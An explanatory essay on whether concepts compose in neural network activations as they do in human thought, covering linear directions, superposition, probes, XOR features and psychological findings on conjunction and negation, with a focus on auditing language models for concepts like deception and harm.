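# Do human concepts compose the same way inside neural networks?

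## Concepts, features and what it means for them to compose

Concept composition means building complex concepts out of simpler ones. Someone who understands "harmful" and "intended" also understands "harmful and intended" and "harmful but not intended" without being taught either. Philosophers and linguists call the same idea about language the principle of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) opens with the standard formulation, in which the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole.

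A neural network has no words inside it, only numbers. Researchers therefore ask whether the numbers for a combined concept follow in some regular way from the numbers for its parts, and whether the result resembles what people do with the same concepts. Most of this work concerns language models, networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. The answer matters to anyone who wants to audit such a model by checking from the inside how it handles harm, honesty or consent, because few of the concepts an auditor cares about are simple. One sentence and three variants of it show the difficulty:

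- "The assistant misled the user."
- "The assistant did not mislead the user." (negation)
- "The assistant misled the user on purpose." (conjunction: there was misleading, and the assistant intended it)
- "The user misled the assistant." (role reversal)

The four share most of their words, and the role reversal has exactly the same words as the original. But an auditor should reach a different verdict on each. The assistant is innocent in the negation, behaves worse in the conjunction than in the original, and is the victim in the role reversal.

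### Activations, directions and features

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, for each word position. This list, called the activation, can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. If the direction has length one, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives how far the activation extends along it. Researchers interpret this total as the strength of a concept at that point in the text.

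A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents and uses. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of the headline should make several properties available at once, including that the text is about tennis, that it mentions Novak Djokovic, that the event took place in England and that the victory was decisive.

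It is hard to define a feature more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature but found this too broad, since "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. They also hesitated to require that people can understand a feature, because a network might discover a useful chemical structure that no chemist has named. The difference between a feature and a mixture matters for composition because "misled on purpose" could be a single feature or just two features that happen to be present together, and an auditor would have to look for it differently in each case.

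The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode many concepts as directions, and that an activation is a weighted sum of them:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , or x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ for short.

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the present text. For any one text, nearly all the strengths are zero. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) gives the hypothesis in this form and shows that adding δ times dᵢ to the activation is the same as raising fᵢ by δ. Only the step from features to activation is linear. Working out whether a passage describes an act of misleading is almost certainly nonlinear, as Elhage and colleagues stress. They expect features to be stored linearly because a typical layer applies a linear function followed by a simple nonlinearity, so the next layer can pick out a linearly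 stored feature in a single step.

Whether the linear representation hypothesis holds depends on how it is stated. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any feature that isn't a direction is simply not one of the features the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. By this standard, "deception is a direction in language models" is too vague to test, but one could test whether a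 direction at layer 15 of a particular model separates deceptive from honest replies in a particular set of dialogues.

### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs far more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, one feature can cause a false reading on another, which is called interference.

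The interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a minimal case in which one feature is stored as +1 and another as −1 on a single number line. A decoder with a threshold can tell which of them is present, so two features fit into one dimension. If both are present, they cancel to zero, and the activation is the same as if neither were. The scheme works because the two features seldom occur together, but a conjunction requires both. A real model can spread its features over thousands of dimensions, so combined features need not cancel completely, but there is still a tradeoff between storing features compactly and combining them.

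*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) estimates how wide a network must be to recover m features when at most k of them are present in any one text. A width proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough if any decoding method is allowed, but the necessary width grows nearly with the square of k if a linear readout has to recover each feature. A network can therefore store features linearly without making them all linearly readable, and the difference between the two widths grows as a text combines more concepts.

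### Reading a concept, and testing whether the model uses it

The standard tool for detecting a concept in a model's activations is a probe, a simple classifier that is usually linear. To build one for the concept "misleading", a researcher collects texts with and without that concept, records the model's activations at one layer, and fits a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the model.

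A probe can only test for the distinction its labels define. Lee and colleagues describe an early case involving a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The network stored the board linearly, in terms of "my piece" against "your piece", and linear probes for that distinction reached 99% accuracy. Researchers had first tried probes for black against white pieces, which reached only 62 to 75% and might have suggested that the board was not stored linearly. Probes for human value concepts could easily have the same problem if a label such as "deceptive" doesn't quite match the distinction the network tracks.

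A successful probe shows only that information is present in the activation, and the network may not use that information to produce its output. Testing whether it does requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation and observes how the output changes. For example, a researcher who has found a direction for misleading could subtract it while the model processes "The assistant misled the user" and then ask the model whether the assistant had been honest. If the answer does not change, the probe has found something the model does not rely on for that question. Engels, Michaud and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They moved the model's activation along the circle during calendar arithmetic, and the output changed as expected from the new position.

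Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from "some decoder can extract it" up to "an account in terms of this feature predicts behaviour it was not fitted to". A successful linear probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. If the probe fails, a nonlinear decoder may still be able to recover the feature. In Shi and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the best linear probe never explains more than half of the variance in either feature, but a decoder with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly when the features are rare enough.

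### A definition of composition

Write r(A) for the activation that a model computes for A, at a stated layer and position. The representation r composes under an operation "op" if there is one rule g such that

r(A op B) = g(r(A), r(B)) for all A and B.

Negation applies to a single concept, so its condition is r(not A) = g(r(A)). Each operation may have its own rule g, but that rule must stay the same whatever concepts it is applied to. If "misled on purpose" and "insulted on purpose" needed different rules, the representation would not compose under conjunction. The condition comes from formal semantics, where Richard Montague in 1970 required the map from expressions to meanings to be a homomorphism, which is a map that preserves structure in this way. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) applied the condition to the representations that neural networks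 learn.

Taken literally, the condition is too easy to meet. Andreas observes that if every input has a distinct structure and the experimenter may pick any rule, some rule will always fit, because a lookup table counts as a rule. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) make the same point about idioms in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*. Some function maps the words of "he kicked the bucket" to the meaning that he died, yet nobody considers the phrase compositional. An experimenter therefore has to commit in advance to a restricted family of rules. The simplest candidate is addition. A more flexible one applies a separate linear map to each part before adding, so the order of the parts matters.

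Elmoznino and colleagues instead ask that the rule be simple, meaning that a short program could implement it, and they treat composition as a matter of degree. They also require the representation to be expressive, because a network that assigned the same activation to every sentence would satisfy the equation perfectly but be useless.

No trained network satisfies this condition exactly, so researchers measure the error. Andreas's method fixes a rule for combining parts, searches for the part vectors whose combinations come closest to the network's actual representations, and uses the remaining distance as the score. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the method to phrases in language models by taking the parts' activations from the model and searching for the rule instead.

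### Two things composition is easily confused with

Compositional generalization is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. It is a property of behaviour, and it doesn't always accompany composition in the activations. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects in an invented code and a listener reconstructs them, with a third of the possible object pairs held back from training. Codes with lower composition error showed a smaller drop in performance from familiar to new objects (r = 0.50). Pairs using those codes also earned lower rewards overall (r = 0.57), largely because many of the codes were degenerate. In some, for example, the speaker sent the same message whatever the objects were. Some pairs generalized well with codes that hardly composed.

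An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, found a tighter link in small language models trained from scratch on commands like "jump twice". When they inserted varying numbers of meaningless words into the training commands, composition error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Penalizing the error during training raised that accuracy (p = 0.023), which is some evidence that the link is causal. The result warrants caution, though, because An and Du represented each phrase by the average of the activations over its words, which builds part of the rule into the measurement.

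Whether the effects of two features add depends on how later layers turn activations into an output, so the effects may not add even when the activations do. Suppose the activations for "misled" and "on purpose" add, each with strength 1, and a later unit triggers a warning only when the two strengths sum to more than 1.5. Inserting either feature alone changes nothing, but inserting both triggers the warning.

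The distinction between behaviour and representation is also central to an older dispute. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that this systematicity requires structured mental representations with reusable parts. Critics of neural networks used this argument to claim that a network either merely implements a symbol system or lacks structure and cannot be systematic. In a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière called this a false choice and argued that current language models compose vectors by a looser kind of variable binding. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, object that much of the modern literature tests systematic behaviour but is presented as an answer to an argument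 about representations.

### Three meanings of "the same way"

Suppose a network's representations do compose. Whether they compose *as people's concepts do* is a further question, and it has at least three readings.

A network can match people on which cases fall under a combined concept, by sorting the same episodes into "misled on purpose" as they do. It can also match their graded judgements and similarities. People may find a forged invoice a better example of misleading someone on purpose than a convenient omission, and a network could agree with every yes-or-no judgement while ranking the examples quite differently. In a small comparison with human ratings, Andreas used vectors for words and two-word phrases. People had rated noun compounds from 0 to 5 for how far the meaning comes from the words, with "graduate student" near the top and "gravy train" near the bottom. Composition error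 under simple addition was lower for the phrases that people rated higher, but the correlation was a modest −0.34.

On the remaining reading, the question is whether networks and people combine concepts by the same process, and matching answers are weak evidence that they do. Vegner and colleagues describe a task from animal psychology in which the subject sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mixed one. Success seemed to show that an animal understood "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to the amount of variety in each set, without reasoning about relations. A network could likewise match people's judgments about what is misleading by using a process that no person uses. That may be harmless on familiar cases, but it leaves open what the network will do when the two processes would give different answers.

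### Why an auditor needs a rule for the whole

An auditor who can read only the individual concepts in a text can't reliably tell what the text says. Suppose the auditor has reliable probes for "assistant", "user", "misled" and "on purpose", each of which detects whether its concept is present somewhere in the text. All four respond to "The assistant misled the user on purpose". They respond equally to "The assistant misled the user, who then left on purpose", which doesn't say that the assistant meant to mislead. Swapping the roles of assistant and user also leaves every reading unchanged, because the probes detect which concepts occur but not binding, which is the matching of roles to participants. If the probe for "misled" responds to the topic, it will also respond to the negated sentence.

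Training a separate probe for each combination does not scale. A thousand concepts yield 499,500 pairs, not counting negations or roles. If a rule held for all A and B, the auditor could calculate the expected activation for a combination from its parts and then look for it in the model, even for combinations nobody had labeled. Without such a rule, a successful check on "misled on purpose" gives no assurance about "coerced on purpose".

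## How people combine concepts

In set logic, pet fish are the things that are both pets and fish. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied whether people's concepts follow this rule, and they have found that people break it in systematic ways. A researcher therefore can't test a network for humanlike composition just by testing whether it follows the rule.

### The guppy problem

People consider some members of a category better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, although both are certainly birds. The usual explanation is that people represent a category by a prototype, a weighted set of properties that its members tend to share and that distinguish them from other things. Hampton and Jönsson (2012) defend this explanation in *Typicality and Compositionality*. The better an item matches the prototype, the more typical it seems and the faster people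 classify it.

In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith asked what happens to typicality when two concepts combine. A guppy is a poor example of a fish, since nobody serves it with fries, and a poor example of a pet, since nobody can stroke it. But it seems an excellent example of a pet fish. Fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1, rules this out. Its usual rule gives a conjunction the smaller of its parts' two degrees, so nothing can be a better pet fish than it is a fish. (When researchers later collected ratings, guppies turned out not to show the effect, as Hampton and Jönsson admit, but plenty of other items do.)

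A more complex formula would not help if its only inputs were still the degrees to which an item fits each concept. Osherson and Smith showed this with a figure halfway between a circle and a square. Because the figure is as good a circle as it is a square, any such formula would give the same answer for "round circle" and "round square". Yet the figure is a much better round square than round circle. The combination must therefore depend on what the concepts contain as well as on how well the item fits each of them. A probe gives only a single strength per concept, which would be too little information for a humanlike rule.

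### Overextension

People sometimes depart from set logic when they decide what belongs to a category, as well as when they judge typicality. In 1988 the psychologist James Hampton asked people whether each activity on a list was a sport and whether it was a game. A week later, they judged whether the same activities belonged to the conjunction of the two. Many people who had said that chess was not a sport now accepted it as a "game which is a sport". Psychologists call it overextension when people accept an item as a member of a conjunction although it fails, or barely passes, the test for one of the parts.

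Sozzo (2018), in *Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts*, collected similar data. For each pair of concepts, 80 people rated 24 items on the separate concepts and 40 people rated them on the conjunction. Sozzo converted the ratings into membership weights between 0 and 1:

| Item | First concept | Second concept | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chili pepper | Spices: 0.975 | Herbs: 0.53 | 0.80 |
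| Goldfish | Pets: 0.925 | Farmyard animals: 0.17 | 0.425 |
| Broccoli | Fruits: 0.09 | Vegetables: 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Olive | Fruits: 0.53 | Vegetables: 0.63 | 0.65 |

Under fuzzy logic, the chili pepper could score at most 0.53 and broccoli at most 0.09. Most of the conjunctions score closer to the average of their two parts, and the olive scores higher than both of its parts. Some of this may come from the wording, because "fruits and vegetables" is also the name of a supermarket aisle, where broccoli belongs. Hampton's phrase "which are also" was meant to exclude that reading, but Hampton and Jönsson report that a later study found the wording made no difference to the size of the effects.

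Another possible flaw in the 1988 experiment was that it always presented the parts before the conjunction. Hampton (1997), in *Conceptual Combination*, removed this flaw by dividing 120 students into six groups, so that nobody judged both a conjunction and its parts. One group judged whether items were birds, another whether they were pets, another whether they were "birds which are also pets", and so on for six pairs of concepts. If 60% of one group call something a bird, no more than about 60% of a similar group should call it a bird which is also a pet. On average, the share accepting the conjunction exceeded this limit by about 10 percentage points. Sampling error probably accounts for some of the excess, since each group had only 20 people and the lower of two noisy percentages tends to understate the true limit. Sampling error is less likely to explain a second dataset that Hampton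 reanalysed, in which 82% of 50 concept pairs showed net overextension and 4% showed the opposite.

Order also mattered. Each of the 12 concepts influenced the judgement more when it appeared in the "which are also" clause than when it came before that clause. "Sports which are also games" is therefore a slightly different category from "games which are also sports". Adding two vectors cannot reproduce this difference, but a rule with a separate linear map for each part could. Apart from order, one concept in each pair also had more influence than the other on average.

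### Rival explanations

Hampton's own explanation is that people merge the two prototypes into a new one and judge items by their similarity to it. Hampton and Jönsson illustrate this with two apples that are equally borderline in ripeness, one redder than the other. The redder apple better matches the merged prototype of a red ripe apple, so its extra redness makes up for its doubtful ripeness. Someone may then accept it as a red ripe apple while denying that it is ripe.

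The same thing happens with a simple count of features. Suppose category A requires two of three features, and category B requires two of three different features. The merged category requires four of the six features. An item with all three A features and one B feature qualifies for "A and B" but not for B.

Merging two concepts also changes their properties. Pets are warm and cuddly and fish are cold and slimy, so a pet fish has to lose one set or the other. A merged concept can also gain properties that neither original concept has. People say that pet birds live in cages, which is not typical of pets or of birds, and they presumably know this from having seen pet birds. They also judged it impossible for birds to talk but possible for pet birds. Since this knowledge comes from outside the two concepts, Hampton and Jönsson weaken the principle of compositionality. In their version, the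 parts and the way they are combined determine a complex concept's content only "together with general knowledge".

Smith and Osherson defended set logic by separating typicality from membership. On their account, prototypes explain which examples seem typical, but a core definition determines what belongs to the category, and these definitions combine logically. *Conceptual combination* (Hampton, 2014), a commentary on quantum models of concepts, agrees that typicality and membership must be distinguished, since a penguin is fully a bird although it is an untypical one. But if Smith and Osherson were right, overextension should disappear, or at least shrink, when people give yes-or-no answers about membership. When those answers were analysed separately in the 1997 experiment, they showed much the same pattern as the typicality ratings. The defence still works for concepts with sharp definitions.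 For example, the necessary conditions for "bachelor" and "doctor" together pick out exactly the people who are both.

A third group of researchers borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. In the basic version of their model, each concept is a vector, and the vector for the conjunction is the rescaled sum of the two. The membership weight μ of an item then works out as

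μ(A and B) = ½ [μ(A) + μ(B)] + an extra term,

where the extra term can be positive or negative. (Quantum theorists call it interference, but it has nothing to do with the interference between features in a network.) For the chili pepper, the average is 0.75, so an extra term of about 0.05 gives the observed 0.80. The full model mixes this with a second component that follows logic, and Sozzo concludes that human thought is likewise a mixture of an "emergent" and a logical mode.

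The model fits many of the ratings, but the extra term can differ from item to item, which makes a good fit less impressive. Diederik Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sozzo had fitted an earlier version to the 1988 data. Hampton adds that only ten people rated each item in those data, too few for such precise modelling. Merged prototypes account for the same effects less exactly, but they show which properties are responsible. They are more useful for comparing people with networks, because a researcher can check whether a network's representation of "pet bird" includes living in a cage.

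### Negation

Negated concepts depart even further from set logic. In the 1997 experiment, 80% of one group called a tree house a building, yet everyone in another group accepted it as a "dwelling which is not a building". For 12% of the items, most of one group accepted the item as an "A which is B" and most of another group accepted it as an "A which is not B". Some people even accept an open contradiction about a borderline case. *Thinking intuitively* (Hampton, 2012) describes a study in which 45% of people shown a picture of men of different heights agreed that one of them was "tall and not tall". Of the 16 people who rejected both "he is tall" and "he is not tall", 11 accepted the conjunction of the two.

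Hampton suggests that negation removes some of a concept's properties and leaves the rest alone. A dwelling that is not a building is no longer permanent, but it is still a place that serves a purpose. Likewise, "someone who is not a bachelor" probably refers to a married man rather than a baby girl, although neither is a bachelor. The negation applies to marital status, the most prominent part of the concept, and the listener still assumes an adult man.

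In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) tracked how people's interpretations of negated adjectives changed over time. In their first experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really good" or "not good" one word at a time and moved a mouse to a point on a scale, for instance from "bad" to "good". After reading "not good", participants first moved the mouse towards "good", between 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. From 700 milliseconds, they moved it towards "bad", but stopped short of where people put "bad" itself. Feedback on their answers might have taught them where to stop, but a replication with 55 people without this feedback found the same pattern, with movement towards the opposite starting at 910 milliseconds.

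The second experiment used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record magnetic fields from the brains of 26 people as they read similar phrases. Zuanazzi and colleagues trained a decoder, much like a probe for brain signals, to tell words such as "good" from words such as "bad" in phrases without negation. When they applied it to negated phrases, it classified them by the adjective they contained, more accurately than chance, at several points between 130 and 550 milliseconds. If the brain had represented "not good" as "bad", the decoder would have consistently labelled "not good" as "bad". A second decoder, trained on both kinds of phrase, was less accurate on the negated ones, which suggests that negation weakened the signal for the adjective.

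The evidence for weakening is less strong than the evidence against inversion, because the two kinds of phrase differed significantly for only about 60 milliseconds (p = 0.04). The MEG recordings also don't show the later shift towards the opposite meaning that appeared in the mouse movements. The task may have hidden this shift, since participants only had to answer a yes-or-no question almost two seconds after reading the adjective.

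If a probe for "deceptive" still responds, more weakly, to "not deceptive", the model might be handling negation in a similar way to people. But Zuanazzi and colleagues tested only opposites with a middle ground, such as good and bad, and they warn that pairs like dead and alive may behave differently. Consent is arguably closer to dead and alive, because someone who "did not consent" to an operation gave no consent, rather than partial consent.

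### Do language models share the raw material?

If people combine concepts by merging prototypes, a network can do the same only if it has prototypes. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for prototypes in more than 40 language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They digitized three classic studies from the 1970s, in which people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared these ratings with the models' vectors for the same words.

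The models reproduced human category boundaries fairly well. Shani and colleagues sorted the vectors into clusters automatically and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter a model's first layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which was as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

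The match with human typicality judgments was much weaker. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this ranking with the human one. The rank correlation was below 0.15 for most models that generate text, and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best matched human typicality less well than the input vectors did. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared words by their active SAE latents instead, and also found little trace of human typicality.

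Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress concepts aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance. Their evidence for this is less convincing. They scored each grouping partly by how far items lie from the centre of their group in the model's own space, and the models' groupings came from an algorithm that minimizes those distances, so human categories were likely to score worse. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it measures typicality by overall similarity to the category word, such as "bird". A model might store how birdlike a robin is along a direction that this measure misses.

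At least one test of what models say, rather than how they represent it, gives a more favourable picture. People distinguish "tigers are striped", which is true of tigers in principle, from "cars have radios", which happens to be true of most cars. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) reports that earlier language models learned how common a property was but struggled with this distinction, while GPT-4 succeeded. So a model can learn at least some of the finer structure of human concepts from text alone.

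None of these comparisons involves combined concepts, but *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests them directly, using 12,315 examples of a phrase and a property. Some properties carry over from a part, some are cancelled (a rotten apple is no longer crisp) and some are emergent, meaning that they appear only in the combination. In one task, the model had to invent a phrase with a given emergent property. If asked for a rare kind of apple, it could correctly answer "a blue apple", since neither apples nor blue things are rare. Models including OpenAI's o1 often chose a phrase in which one of the parts already had the property. They did better when Song and colleagues had them first explore ideas related to both parts, as one would expect if emergent properties come from general knowledge. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current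 ones can do.

*Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025) argues that ChatGPT's answers about combined concepts show the effects that the quantum researchers study, breaking the same limits of classical probability as people's answers do. This is again evidence about answers, and it does not establish that the model's activations for "sport" and "game" combine into anything like a merged prototype.

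### Humanlike or logical composition

To show that a network composes concepts as people do, a researcher would have to find in it both people's correct answers and their departures from logic. The network should classify chess as a "game which is a sport" more readily than as a sport, and should give a concept more weight in the "which" clause than before it. It should associate pet birds with living in cages. Its representation of "not good" should contain a weakened form of its representation of "good".

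Such a network might not satisfy the previous section's definition of composition, which allows the rule g to use only the representations of the parts. People also use what they know about the world. The knowledge stored in a network's weights could be counted as part of g, but then g would be far from simple, and an auditor could no longer work out a combination's representation from the parts alone.

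An auditor may not want a model to combine concepts the way people do. Suppose a model scores an act 0.9 for harm and 0.3 for intention, and each concept has a threshold of 0.5. By set logic, the act is not an intended harm, because its intention score is below the threshold. But a system that adds the two scores and compares the total with 1.0 would classify it as one, because the high harm score makes up for the low intention score. People may well reason this way about serious accidents, but a rule that requires both harm and intention is supposed to prevent that reasoning.

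General rules raise a similar problem. Hampton reports that when people compared "all lambs are friendly" with "all dirty German lambs are friendly", about half considered them equally likely. The rest picked the first as more likely about ten times as often as the second, although the first can't be true unless the second is. An auditor who has established that a model treats all coercion as wrong would want that to hold for unusual kinds of coercion too.

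In other cases, the way people combine concepts is better than set logic. Coercion removes what makes something consent, so "coerced consent" is not a kind of consent. A model that treated the phrase as the overlap between coerced things and consent would conclude that the person had consented.

People seem able to combine concepts both by a logical rule and by merging their prototypes. Hampton and Jönsson point out that anyone will agree that "a flug which is also a loki" is a flug, without knowing what either word means. They propose that people can use either method on the same prototypes. An auditor therefore has to decide for each concept whether the model should compose it by logic or by merging. If by logic, Hampton's constraints on groups of people also apply to the model's probabilities. The model should never assign "harmful and intended" a higher probability than it assigns to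 either "harmful" or "intended" alone, and its probabilities for "harmful and intended" and "harmful and not intended" should add up to its probability for "harmful".

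## Combining two concepts by adding their directions

The simplest rule for combining two concepts is addition. Suppose a model represents "misled" along one direction and "on purpose" along another. If the linear representation hypothesis holds for both, a text that expresses both concepts produces an activation that contains the sum of the two directions, without an extra step to combine them. A later layer, or an auditor, can then measure the activation along each direction, add the two values, and check whether the total passes a threshold.

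### The arithmetic of overlap

Let each direction have length one, and let each concept have strength 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The cosine of the angle between the directions measures their overlap, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they coincide. A concept adds 1 to its own reading and the cosine to the other concept's reading, which gives these totals:

| Concepts in the text | Total at cosine 0 | Total at cosine 0.6 | Total at cosine c |
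|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the two | 1 | 1.6 | 1 + c |
| Both | 2 | 3.2 | 2 + 2c |

If the directions for "misled" and "on purpose" are at right angles, an auditor can add the two readings and use a threshold of 1.5 to detect when both concepts are present. If the directions have a cosine of 0.6, "misled" alone contributes 1 to its own reading and 0.6 to the reading for "on purpose". The total of 1.6 passes the threshold, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the assistant misled the user on purpose. Any cosine above 0.5 causes the same error.

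A threshold of 2.4 would fix this pair, but the auditor has to know the angle to choose it, and it won't suit a pair with a different angle. (Known angles are also useful for predicting which new combinations will fail.)

The auditor could instead change the readings. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) distinguish the vectors a model uses to store its features from the vectors a probe uses to read them, which can differ. At cosine 0.6, subtracting 0.6 times the "on purpose" reading from the "misled" reading and dividing by 0.64 gives exactly 1 when "misled" is present and 0 when it isn't, regardless of the other concept. This correction amplifies random variation in the activation by 25%, and at cosine 0.95 it more than triples it. The auditor also has to correct for every overlapping feature, and under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so no linear probe can cancel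 them all.

Most overlaps between directions are too small to matter. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, and even 100 unrelated features together would typically shift a reading by only about 0.16. But the concepts an auditor wants to combine are usually related. Harm, deception and intention appear in the same kinds of text, so their directions probably overlap more than random ones do.

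Adding two directions can cause problems even when they are at right angles. As in the earlier example of harm and intention, a strong reading for one concept can make up for the absence of the other. Requiring each reading to pass its own threshold would prevent this, as long as each threshold is higher than the false reading from the other concept. A sum also loses the information about who has which property. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* addresses this by multiplying vectors instead.

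### AND, OR and XOR

The same total can detect other combinations. If the directions are at right angles, a threshold of 0.5 detects "A or B" and a threshold of 1.5 detects "A and B". No single threshold can detect "exactly one of A and B", which logicians call exclusive or (XOR), because it would have to accept a total of 1 while rejecting both 0 and 2. An auditor might need XOR to find cases where one party to an agreement consented and the other did not.

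Weighting the two readings differently doesn't let a linear readout compute XOR. If the activations add, the readout's value for "both" plus its value for "neither" equals its value for "only A" plus its value for "only B". For XOR, the first two values must be below the threshold and the last two above it, which would make the first sum smaller than the second. A linear readout can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

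A network can overcome this limit by computing a third feature, a direction for "both" that has strength 1 only when A and B occur together. The reading for A plus the reading for B minus twice the reading for "both" is then 1 when exactly one of the concepts is present and 0 otherwise, which is XOR.

Language models appear to have many such features. In the AI Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of "contains the word *true*" and "contains the word *banana*", which has no obvious use to the model. When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights and tried a similar pair of features, the probe no longer beat 75%, the score for getting three of the four combinations of the two features right, so the XOR came from something the model had learned.

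One commenter suggested that the model doesn't compute XOR as such. It may just compute A slightly differently when B is present, for instance because some of the components that carry information between words serve both features and have less capacity for each. The activation for both concepts is then the sum of the two directions plus a small systematic remainder, and this remainder does the work of the "both" feature. The explanation fits the observation that XOR features are much fainter than the features they come from. If it is right, a readable XOR is evidence that the activations do not quite add. (XORs with the word "not" also matter for truth probes, since adding "not" to a statement flips its truth.)

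### Above and to the left

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested addition directly on spatial relations in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters short sentences about the positions of 61 objects, such as "The cup is above the table". They averaged the activations for each relation, then compared the sum of the averages for "above" and "left" with the average for "diagonally above and left".

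Across the four diagonals, the mean cosine between the sum and the actual average was 0.993 in a reduced space, an angle of about 6°. In the full activation space, it was 0.395, an angle of about 67°.

Principal component analysis produced the reduced space by keeping only the directions along which the vectors vary most. It kept three of about 3,000 dimensions, chosen because the spatial relations differ along them. The comparison therefore ignores anything else that distinguishes the diagonal from its parts. In the full space, the direction of the sum accounts for only about 16% of the squared length of the actual vector (0.395 squared). The other 84% may be harmless, since sentences about diagonals also use different words.

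High cosines are also easier to get in a few dimensions. In a plane, any arrow that points up and to the left is within 45° of the exact diagonal, which guarantees a cosine of at least 0.71. The result of 0.993 is well above that, so it is good evidence that the *spatial part* of the activation adds, but the sum does not closely match the full activation. The fit was looser when Tehenan and colleagues added "in front" and "behind" and tested twelve combinations in three dimensions. The sums were then off by 4° to 34° in the reduced space, and even the four original diagonals were off by 23° to 28°.

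They also tested whether the model uses these directions by adding one of them to the activation and asking the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind". These trials added one direction at a time, so they don't show that adding "above" and "left" together makes the model answer "above and to the left".

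Space is a favourable case for addition because positions in the physical world add as vectors. Moving up and then left takes an object to the upper left. There is no comparable reason to expect harm and intention to add.

### General and specific concepts

Every bird is an animal with some further properties, so "bird" can be treated as a combination of "animal" and whatever sets birds apart. In 2025, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that language models represent it as just such a sum:

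vector for "bird" = vector for "animal" + a difference at right angles to it.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain that moving an activation from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal it represents without making it any less likely to represent an animal. If the differences between kinds of animal are at right angles to the "animal" direction, every kind has the same value along that direction, and that value is a clean test of whether something is an animal.

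On this account, a large overlap between directions can be correct. If the "animal" vector and the difference have the same length, the cosine between "bird" and "animal" is 0.71, which reflects the fact that a bird is an animal. The overlap of 0.6 in the earlier example caused an error because misleading someone and acting on purpose are separate matters. An auditor who finds that "lying" overlaps with "deceiving" therefore can't tell from the angle alone whether the overlap is interference or part of the meaning.

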